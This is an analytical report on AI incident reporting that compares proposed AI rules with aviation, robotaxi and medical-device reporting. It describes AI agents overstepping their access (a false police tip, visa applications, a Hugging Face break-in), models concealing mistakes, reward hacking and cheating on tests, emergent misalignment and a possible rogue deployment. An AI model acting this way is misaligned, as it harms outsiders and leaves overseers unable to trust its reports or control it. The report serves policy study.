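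The delay between an incident and a warning consists mainly of the time the developer takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. The false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July 2026 shows why the two should be measured separately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

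| Event | Time to detect | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | About ten weeks | One or two weeks |
| Hugging Face breach | Seven to nine days | Less than a day |

The police criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the tip, and most of that time went on detection. A 72-hour deadline for notifying the police would have saved about a week, but better monitoring could have saved more than two months.

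All four sets of rules count the deadline from when the developer learns of an incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred. This is fair, because nobody can report what they do not know, but it gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one that looks carefully. New York's wording partly addresses this problem. Its 72 hours begin once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, so the developer cannot extend the deadline by putting off a formal decision. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this and the shorter deadline as improvements on California's law. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a similar standard in the EU's Code, where reasonable suspicion that a model caused the harm is enough.

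The Code goes further by requiring companies to look for incidents. They must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Outside reports matter because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than monitors.

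Governments should ask companies for the dates when an incident happened, when they detected it and when they sent each notice. Governments could then tell a company that was slow to detect an incident from one that knew about it but kept quiet. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems already asks for start, end and detection dates. However, Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not define the end date, which could be when the company repaired the system or when the harm stopped.

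### The White House's demand

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer cites no law that makes this binding. A company might still comply to keep the government's goodwill, but a demand without a written definition or penalty is hard to enforce, and companies can easily interpret it narrowly.

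At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. On 3 November, Hoefer said the government was still building the reporting system. For now, developers can voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA.

The two efforts cover different events. The task force is interested in jailbreaks, for instance, while the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. A developer may therefore have to classify an event before it knows which office to tell. A single federal contact point would avoid this, because officials there could pass the report to the right agency.

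A federal standard could also simplify reporting to the states. California and New York can both accept compliance with federal rules or guidance that are at least roughly as strict as their own. New York would still receive a copy of each report.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI announced its own system for publishing incidents in September 2026. Any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

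- Ready for disclosure: OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Minor investigation: it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Large investigation, or the "slow track": it sets no fixed timetable.

OpenAI published six reports with the announcement. They describe models that wrote their own instructions into task summaries, concealed mistakes, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, or shared files with other agents without permission. Such events would probably fall below every threshold in the table of laws, so the framework gives the public information it would not otherwise get. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave.

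The slow track is the weakest part of the framework because it sets no deadline for the most serious cases. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. A public report may therefore describe a model uploading a file to cite it within days of the event, while a break-in at another company could go unreported for much longer. Complex cases take longer to investigate, which justifies delaying the final report but not the first notice. OpenAI could publish a short notice within 12 business days and add updates every four weeks, as the EU's Code requires for reports to regulators.

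OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs in, whether to tell affected outsiders and whether to publish anything, so readers cannot tell how many cases it left out. It would help if OpenAI published how many cases staff flagged, investigated and withheld, with a general reason for withholding each one. This would not reveal sensitive details.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a GovAI brief published on 18 September, Zaheed Kara argues that governments should use reports to prevent further incidents, not just to learn that one has happened. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, his recommendations would have had roughly these effects.

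| Recommendation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Require reports of near misses | Officials would have heard about the agents' internet access before the breach |
| 2. Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have argued that a test was exempt |
| 3. Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders could have examined the decision to restart the tests |
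| 4. Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face might have known sooner whom to call |
| 5. Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators would not have depended on what OpenAI chose to store |
| 6. Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting its doubts |
| 7. Require a plan for repairs, check that it happens and share the lessons | Other developers could have looked for the same weaknesses |

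The first and third recommendations would probably have helped most. The fifth is the cheapest and has support in Europe. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the European Commission's concern that signs of a coming incident are scattered and easily overwritten, so companies should record them before anything goes wrong.

Reports of near misses could overwhelm an agency if the definition is too broad. If unsanctioned actions were as frequent as in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, a developer with as many test runs as Anthropic reviewed would have to send the government more than 11,000 reports. At half an hour each, one official would need about three years to read them. Developers should report serious near misses individually and the rest only as totals for each type.

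### What the rules leave unsettled

For a July 2026 workshop, Sidhu and colleagues reviewed definitions, monitoring practices and reporting forms and found little consistency among them. Several of the open problems they list affect whether anyone could learn from the reports.

It isn't always clear how to count incidents. About 700 agents attacked one company over a weekend, which could be one incident or 700. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications in two different months. Counting each failure once would hide how often it recurred, while counting every action would make one busy agent look like a widespread problem. A report could avoid the choice by giving the number of separate failures, actions and victims.

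Officials also need to decide what a report is for. A few facts are enough to alert them to an emergency, but researchers comparing causes across hundreds of cases need standard categories for the model, its permissions and the safeguards that failed. The European Commission's form mainly asks open questions about what went wrong, while the OECD's framework has detailed categories for causes such as over-reliance and human error. Open questions suit the first report, when nobody knows the cause, and the final report is the better place for detailed categories.

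The forms also differ on who might be harmed. Sidhu and colleagues find that the Commission's form concentrates on users. But Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke in, and the Philadelphia police were not using Claude. A form for reporting agents' mistakes needs a place to record harm to people who never chose to use the system.

Sidhu and colleagues also leave open how to balance monitoring against privacy. They don't settle how companies should share responsibility for noticing a failure when one trains a model, another builds a product with it and a third runs that product.

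### Protecting candid reports or keeping companies liable

A useful incident report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts. A company that fears a lawsuit may report late, or have its lawyers remove everything another developer could learn from.

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Let *L* be the legal cost that a company expects from reporting an incident, *q* the chance that the incident would become public anyway, and *P* the penalty for hiding it. If the company considers only money, it reports when

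*L* < *q*(*L* + *P*)

Suppose that *L* is $20 million and *P* is $1 million, the maximum in California. The company then reports only if it thinks the chance that the incident will come out is above 95%. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, but a company still lost $21 million when an incident it had hidden came out, reporting would make sense at any chance above 5%. Without that protection, the penalty would have to be $400 million to have the same effect. The EU's maximum fine reaches that level for a company with about $13 billion in annual turnover, but American state penalties are far lower.

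These figures are invented. Companies also care about their reputation and the safety of their products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published damaging facts that no law required them to publish. But a reporting system should not depend on companies continuing to do so.

Existing protection for those who report incidents is limited. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists can't use those laws to get them, but a court might still order a company to hand over the same facts. Neither state's AI law stops people from suing under other laws. New York's act does not let private citizens sue over violations of the act, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see these provisions as a way to reduce the liability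 risk for those who report. In the EU, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that this principle has yet to be proven in practice.

The case for liability is that it gives developers a reason to prevent harm and compensates victims. It also brings out facts that a confidential report would keep from the public. Families suing over deaths they blame on chatbots may learn more from court documents than from any state agency's summary. If a company could make evidence unusable in court by putting it in an incident report, it would have a reason to report everything embarrassing to avoid paying damages.

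The best compromise is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to admit the report as evidence of fault but still let a victim obtain the underlying logs and emails and question witnesses. Regulators could reduce or waive fines for a company that reports quickly and completely, and restore them if it left out something important. Aviation regulators already offer pilots a similar bargain. GovAI's suggestion to start with a trial scheme is sensible, because nobody yet knows how much protection AI developers need before they will report candidly.

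### Smaller developers, open models and deployers

The American laws concentrate on a handful of companies. SB 53's stated aim is to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It acknowledges that smaller developers' models might become dangerous later and would then need further legislation. The law encourages reports about less powerful models but does not require them.

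Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this approach already misses too much, because the amount of computing used in training does not show what access an agent has or how much supervision it gets. They would judge risk partly by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded ones were designed for unconstrained environments.

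Replit, whose AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, would have a duty to report the incident under SB 53 only if it had trained a frontier model itself. Even then, the loss of one customer's database would not have met the law's threshold. The Arkansas home-care algorithm was much simpler than a modern chatbot, yet it gave disabled people the wrong number of hours of care. In the EU, a similar system for allocating public care would probably count as high-risk, so a serious failure might have to be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act once the postponed rules apply.

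Developers of open models cannot see what happens when the models run on other people's computers, so requiring only developers to report incidents would produce few reports. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply, adapt and use a model. A hospital that runs an open model could report that the model gave dangerous advice, and the developer could warn other users. Private individuals who run a model at home would still be hard to reach, and someone who uses one for an attack will not report it.

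The main objection to a reporting duty is cost. A small company may not have a lawyer to decide whether an event qualifies, or staff to write a root-cause analysis. But if the duty begins only after serious harm, the only cost to companies with no such incidents would be learning the rules. The first report could be a one-page form, with a fuller investigation only if an official asks for it. Matias and Zhang also recommend public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

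Wider reporting would produce duplicates, since a developer, a deployer and a victim might all report the same failure. Duplicates are useful if officials can match them, because the developer may know which version of the model was running and the victim knows what it damaged. Each report should therefore name the model version and, where possible, the agent's identifier, so that officials can count the failure only once and still learn what each party saw.

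## Has incident reporting made aircraft, robotaxis and medical devices safer?

Reporting rules for AI are too new for anyone to measure their effect, but other industries have reported failures to the US government for years. In aviation and on the roads, these reports have led to fixes for specific hazards. It is much harder to show how many accidents the reports prevented. The rules for robotaxis also did not cover one dangerous fault because it had not caused a crash.

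### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

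The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to fund a reporting system and asked the space agency NASA to run it. Pilots could trust NASA more easily because it has no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone can send it a report, and most come from people who work in aviation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

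1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it, leaving out who reported it.
3. They combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer analysis. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of the report, and destroy the original.
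5. They add an anonymous version of the analysed reports to a public database.

A pilot who has broken a rule also has a selfish reason to report it. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
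- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The immunity therefore covers honest mistakes that ended without an accident, and gives no protection to a pilot who crashes.

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports, and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month. It has sent about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle there while waiting, so a pilot could have turned the opposite way from what the controller expected. The FAA replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. NASA says reports also contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight.

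Flying has become much safer since 1976, but NASA acknowledges that the accidents its system prevented "are unknowable". Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the system's effect. Soon after the TWA crash, for example, regulators required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and engines, simulators and collision-avoidance systems also improved. ASRS covered the whole country from the start, so there were no similar American airlines without it to compare.

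The number of reports also doesn't show whether reporting made flying safer. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first, and that monthly figure has grown about 25-fold while flying became safer. More reports can mean that people trust the system more, or that the form is easier to send.

The evidence is better for individual hazards, because we can follow a case like Gipper from the report to the promised correction. But NASA chooses which successes to publish, and a few examples do not show what share of its alerts led to a repair. NASA also has no authority to fix hazards, so it depends on the FAA, airports and airlines to act.

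### What robotaxi companies must report

Robotaxis are AI systems already subject to mandatory incident reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within certain limits, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays attentive. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

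NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A collision between two other cars also counts if a robotaxi contributed to it. The company cannot wait to verify the facts before reporting, because a news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the deadline. The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's AI law.

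The current deadlines depend on how serious the crash is:

| Deadline | Crashes the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; for automated driving systems, also any crash after which a vehicle needed towing |
| 15th of the next month | Other crashes of automated driving systems with over $1,000 of damage, or with less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

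These rules took effect in June 2025. NHTSA dropped an earlier one-day deadline, added the $1,000 threshold, mostly stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and ended the monthly form for companies with nothing to report. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that about 110 companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on some 9,600 reports and updates, down from 31,319 hours under the old rules. The new total is the work of about ten full-time employees for the whole industry, so mandatory reporting need not be expensive.

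The changes make it harder to follow trends, since a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect only the new threshold. NHTSA warns that some of its charts of the older data count a crash more than once when several companies reported it.

NHTSA also turned down requests to collect mileage, near misses and independently verified reports. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Verification would delay the first report, which is a good reason not to require it at that stage. The case against collecting mileage is weaker, because robotaxi companies already know how far their cars drive. Without mileage, nobody can tell from the reports whether a company with 50 crashes is safer than one with five.

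### What Cruise left out

A report is also of limited use if the company leaves out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged the victim. Readers of that report could have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and the robotaxi had been unlucky to be involved. The dragging showed that the robotaxi's software could move the car with a person trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused it of withholding information. Cruise recalled its software in November. In 2024, it admitted to filing a false report and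 paid fines, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

The order made Cruise give an account of the crash that investigators could check against video, but it did not ensure that the account was complete. The later penalties gave other companies a reason to be more candid, but they came too late to help officials judge the danger in the first days after the crash. NHTSA is right that it can investigate further when a report looks suspicious, but Cruise's first report gave little reason for suspicion because it described an accident that someone else had started. For the most serious crashes, the agency could require companies to submit video and vehicle data with the first report.

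### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the record that opened the agency's investigation that October, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The General Order did not require Waymo to report the incident, because the car had not hit anyone.

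The next January, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries, and the order requires such a crash to be reported within five days. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that its model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The order therefore covers a collision in which the car may have done better than a human driver, but not an illegal pass that narrowly misses a child.

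Most of the evidence about school buses came from school districts' cameras on the buses. Austin's school district listed 19 violations by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district says that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

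Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. A software recall does not require a trip to a garage, and according to the report, all the affected vehicles already had the corrected software.

The violations continued. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin had recorded a total of 23 by late January, and Atlanta nine since the previous May. Austin therefore recorded 14 violations in roughly eleven school weeks before Waymo's assurance and nine in roughly eight school weeks after it. The weekly rate fell from about 1.3 to 1.1, which is too small a change to show that the repair had worked. Waymo may also have had more cars on the road by then, and some of the later violations may have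 happened before it finished the update.

Better bus-detection software in the car might not have prevented one of these incidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a robotaxi that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but a fix would have to cover the remote staff as well as the car.

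The NTSB added another violation, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to the radio station Talk1370. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

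That is encouraging, because at Austin's earlier rate of about one violation per school week, that city alone would have had well over a dozen by November. But violations can occur without anyone issuing a citation. NHTSA can check by asking for Waymo's own records of encounters with school buses.

Human drivers pass school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by people, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. This does not show that Waymo was safer, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. A fair comparison would need to count how often each group met a stopped bus. Reporting a robotaxi's mistake is also more useful than reporting a person's, because a good software update corrects every car in the fleet, while a fine may teach only one driver to stop.

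### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Blad reports that Waymo said its car's braking in Santa Monica demonstrated the safety benefit of its technology. One crash cannot show whether robotaxis are safer overall, and Waymo has an interest in the answer, so outsiders need to be able to compare crash rates themselves. They would need mileage data, which NHTSA does not collect, and a suitable group of human drivers to compare against. A national average includes motorway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than city driving. People also leave many minor collisions unreported, while a robotaxi's sensors record them.

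Deaths are easier to count but rare. US road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule also used for chatbot tests, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week.

Even if Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers, that would not show that incident reporting was the cause, because Waymo might have built safe cars without the order. The school-bus fault also shows that a low average crash rate can hide a serious problem in one situation.

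### Why medical AI is harder to monitor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Makers must also report malfunctions that are likely to cause such harm if they happen again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The same rules apply to devices that use AI. The reports go into a public database.

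Incident reporting works best when someone can see that a device has failed, as when a pump stops delivering a drug. Much medical AI instead produces a judgement, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and even good software is sometimes wrong. Suppose a program finds 90% of cancers when a hospital first installs it, but only 85% after the hospital buys a different scanner. Among 600 patients with cancer, the program now misses 90 instead of 60. Doctors can't tell whether a particular patient is one of the extra 30, so they may not realise there is a malfunction to report.

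A form that covers a single event is a poor way to report a fault like this. To find the fault, the hospital would have to compare the program's results with later diagnoses, separately for each scanner and group of patients. It would also have to record what the doctor did, since a wrong result does less harm if the doctor overrules it.

The FDA's reports also do not show how often people use each device. Ten reports about one product and none about another may mean only that more hospitals use the first, or that its maker is more conscientious about reporting. Companies and doctors may fail to report what they see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of reactions to vaccines. The reports can reveal particular defects in medical AI, but a small number of reports is poor evidence that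 it is safe, and a change in the number cannot show whether reporting has made it safer.

### The argument for doing the same with AI

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024. It argues that even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology that people are adopting quickly. Governments should therefore collect reports of harm after release, as they do for aircraft, vehicles and vaccines. Bommasani and colleagues expect four benefits:

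- Officials learn about harms that nobody had predicted.
- Companies fix problems before they lead to expensive accidents.
- Government and industry share information and respond together.
- The cost is limited, because a company has to report only when something happens.

ASRS supports the first and third of these. It accepts any report that someone thinks worth sending, so it can reveal hazards that no regulator had listed, and it passes warnings to whoever can act on them. The General Order is weaker on the first point because it covers only crashes. The estimate of ten full-time jobs supports the claim about cost, but Bommasani and colleagues also cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. The cost depends on how many events qualify and how closely officials examine them.

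They recommend starting with a narrow set of harms, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and widening it later. The school-bus case shows the danger of a narrow definition, because the first violations fell outside it. They also suggest combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which would reduce this danger because anyone could report something unexpected even if the mandatory part were narrow.

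They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This is unwise, because incident reports are most useful for the failures that tests missed. For example, OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and still released a model that flattered users. Good testing might justify a shorter reporting form, but developers should still have to report serious harm.

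### What chatbots and agents lack

The three older reporting systems differ on five features that determine what reporting can achieve. Chatbots and general-purpose agents do worse on most of them.

| Feature | Aviation | Robotaxis | Medical devices | Chatbots and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of an event | ASRS accepts anything that seems unsafe | Yes, but only for crashes | Clear for deaths and injuries, less so for wrong judgements | Differs between laws; some exclude most harmful conversations |
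| Denominator (amount of use) | The FAA counts flights separately | Companies know their mileage, but the order does not require it | Usually missing | Companies can count conversations and tasks, but need not report them |
| Protection for reporters | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Little; most of each report is public | A report is not an admission of fault | Some confidentiality, but little protection from lawsuits |
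| Independent analyst | NASA | The NTSB, in cases it investigates | None built into the reporting system | Usually only at the company's invitation |
| Power to compel repairs | The FAA has it; NASA does not | NHTSA can order a recall | The FDA can order a recall | No general power in the United States; more in the EU |

Incident reporting works best in aviation because three agencies divide the work. NASA receives confidential reports, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA enforces the rules. If the FAA had collected the reports itself, pilots would have had more reason not to file them. Incident reporting for AI could use the same division, with one body to receive candid reports and another to order repairs.

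The denominator, total use, would be the easiest feature to add because companies that host their own models already know how much people use them. A company could report total use for each type of task without revealing anyone's conversations.

Reportable AI incidents can also be defined clearly. Mandatory reporting could begin with deaths and serious injuries linked to chatbots, and with cases where agents act on outsiders' systems without permission. Gradual harms such as emotional dependence would need regular studies instead because, as with a cancer detector that slowly becomes less accurate, there is often no single event to report.

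An independent analyst would need money and skilled staff, but the workload is manageable. Even a very broad near-miss rule might require one developer to file only about 11,000 reports, roughly the number NASA receives in a month. AI reports might take longer to read, though, because agents' records can be very long.

Protection for reporters is harder to copy. ASRS protects individuals, who usually know when they have made a mistake. An engineer at an AI company could have similar protection for reporting a near miss, while the company stayed liable for any harm. But a user may not realise that a chatbot has misled them, and an agent's account of its own actions can be false. AI reporting would therefore depend more on monitoring and on outsiders, as the school-bus investigation depended on the districts' cameras.

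In the United States, a general power to compel repairs would probably need new legislation. The power would work best for models that a company runs on its own computers. Waymo owned every car in its recall and could update them all, and OpenAI can replace a faulty version of ChatGPT in much the same way. No regulator could make a developer repair every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

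## Are present failures early warnings of larger ones?

Most of the agent failures of 2025 and 2026 did little lasting damage. Jason Lemkin got his database back, and a police website marked the false murder tip as spam. Many people who worry about more capable AI still treat such cases as early warnings. Their argument has three premises:

1. Present failures have causes that will persist in later systems.
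2. In stronger systems with more access, the same causes will do more harm.
3. The small failures appear early enough for people to act on them.

Present failures are a poor guide to future ones if their causes disappear or stay harmless. Even if the causes persist and become more dangerous, small failures are useful warnings only if they come early enough for people to act before larger ones occur.

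### Ten years of reward hacking

Reward hacking is a good test of whether causes persist, because researchers have studied it for a decade. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. Clark and Amodei called this harmless in a game but thought it pointed to a general problem with rewarding whatever is easy to measure.

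DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". To design a potential-based reward for the boat, let Φ(*s*) be its distance along the course in state *s*. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a move from *s* to *s*′ earns

*F* = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

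If a boat returning to its starting point has gained and lost equal amounts of reward, going in circles gives it no net reward. In CoastRunners, however, the targets gave points again on every lap.

This repair is possible because distance along a racecourse is easy to measure. Nobody has a similar measure of software quality, so developers train coding models on stand-ins such as passing a set of tests.

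METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one collection of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, which implies at least 30% of runs. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on the second collection because the model could see the entire scoring program.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. On one task, the model planned to cheat in 80% of attempts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results with other instructions. The rate was still 80% when METR asked the model not to cheat, and it was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR made only 20 attempts with each wording, so the differences could be due to chance, but the instructions clearly did not solve the problem.

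A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model cheated often enough to make the measurement of its ability unreliable. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

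### A shared cause or a shared name?

The boat's circling and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating both fit the definition of reward hacking, but they may not have the same cause. The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race. As METR observed in 2025, older cases like this could be explained by a lack of ability, which better models would overcome. That explanation doesn't fit o3. After it had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

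In both cases, training strengthened whatever behavior scored well, but only the boat-racing agent lacked any understanding of what people wanted. Reward hacking persisted as AI systems learned more about people, although someone who saw the boat in 2016 could reasonably have expected it to fade. The two failures therefore partly share a cause, because the training method still rewards the measure instead of the intention.

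Rogero cites more direct evidence for this from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers trained o3 to hold certain assumptions about what its users, developer and automatic grader preferred. When the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions, o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

Training on rewards may not be the only cause of cheating, however. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that studies of large models leave open whether cheating comes purely from this training or was already latent in what the model had learned from text and examples. If it is partly latent, better tests would remove only part of the cause.

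Cheating also does not become steadily more common as models improve. Rogero, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares three sets of results. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Claude models, but on another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. MIRI campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, so it has little reason to play down the trend, which makes its report of mixed results more credible.

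### When the same behaviour does more harm

Present failures can be a warning even if the failure rate falls, because

expected harm = number of tasks × failures per task × harm per failure

Suppose a new model fails half as often per task as the old one, but people give it 100 times as many tasks, and its wider access makes each failure ten times as harmful. The total expected harm is then 500 times as high.

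The Hugging Face breach shows how much access can matter. In tests METR reported on 26 June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests and expected answers. About two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Some ran on the same model, but most ran on a different one, so the breach was not simply a larger version of what METR had seen.

METR also studied what the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might do inside those companies (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people's knowledge. This is a judgement about what could happen, so it is much weaker evidence than an observed case.

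These examples involve the same kind of behaviour with greater access. More worryingly, a narrow fault could make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

### Two experiments on emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). In the original paper, about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned.

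The researchers also trained two control models. They trained one on secure answers to the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the second control used identical code, Betley and colleagues suggested that the original model's misalignment came from what its training examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

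Later tests found misalignment in that control too. When Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 after the same classroom training, using questions framed as material for a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The effect varies between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies GPT-4o and a coding version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, as the most affected.

No careful developer would deliberately train a model on thousands of examples of hidden security flaws and nothing else. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic cause:

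1. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training.
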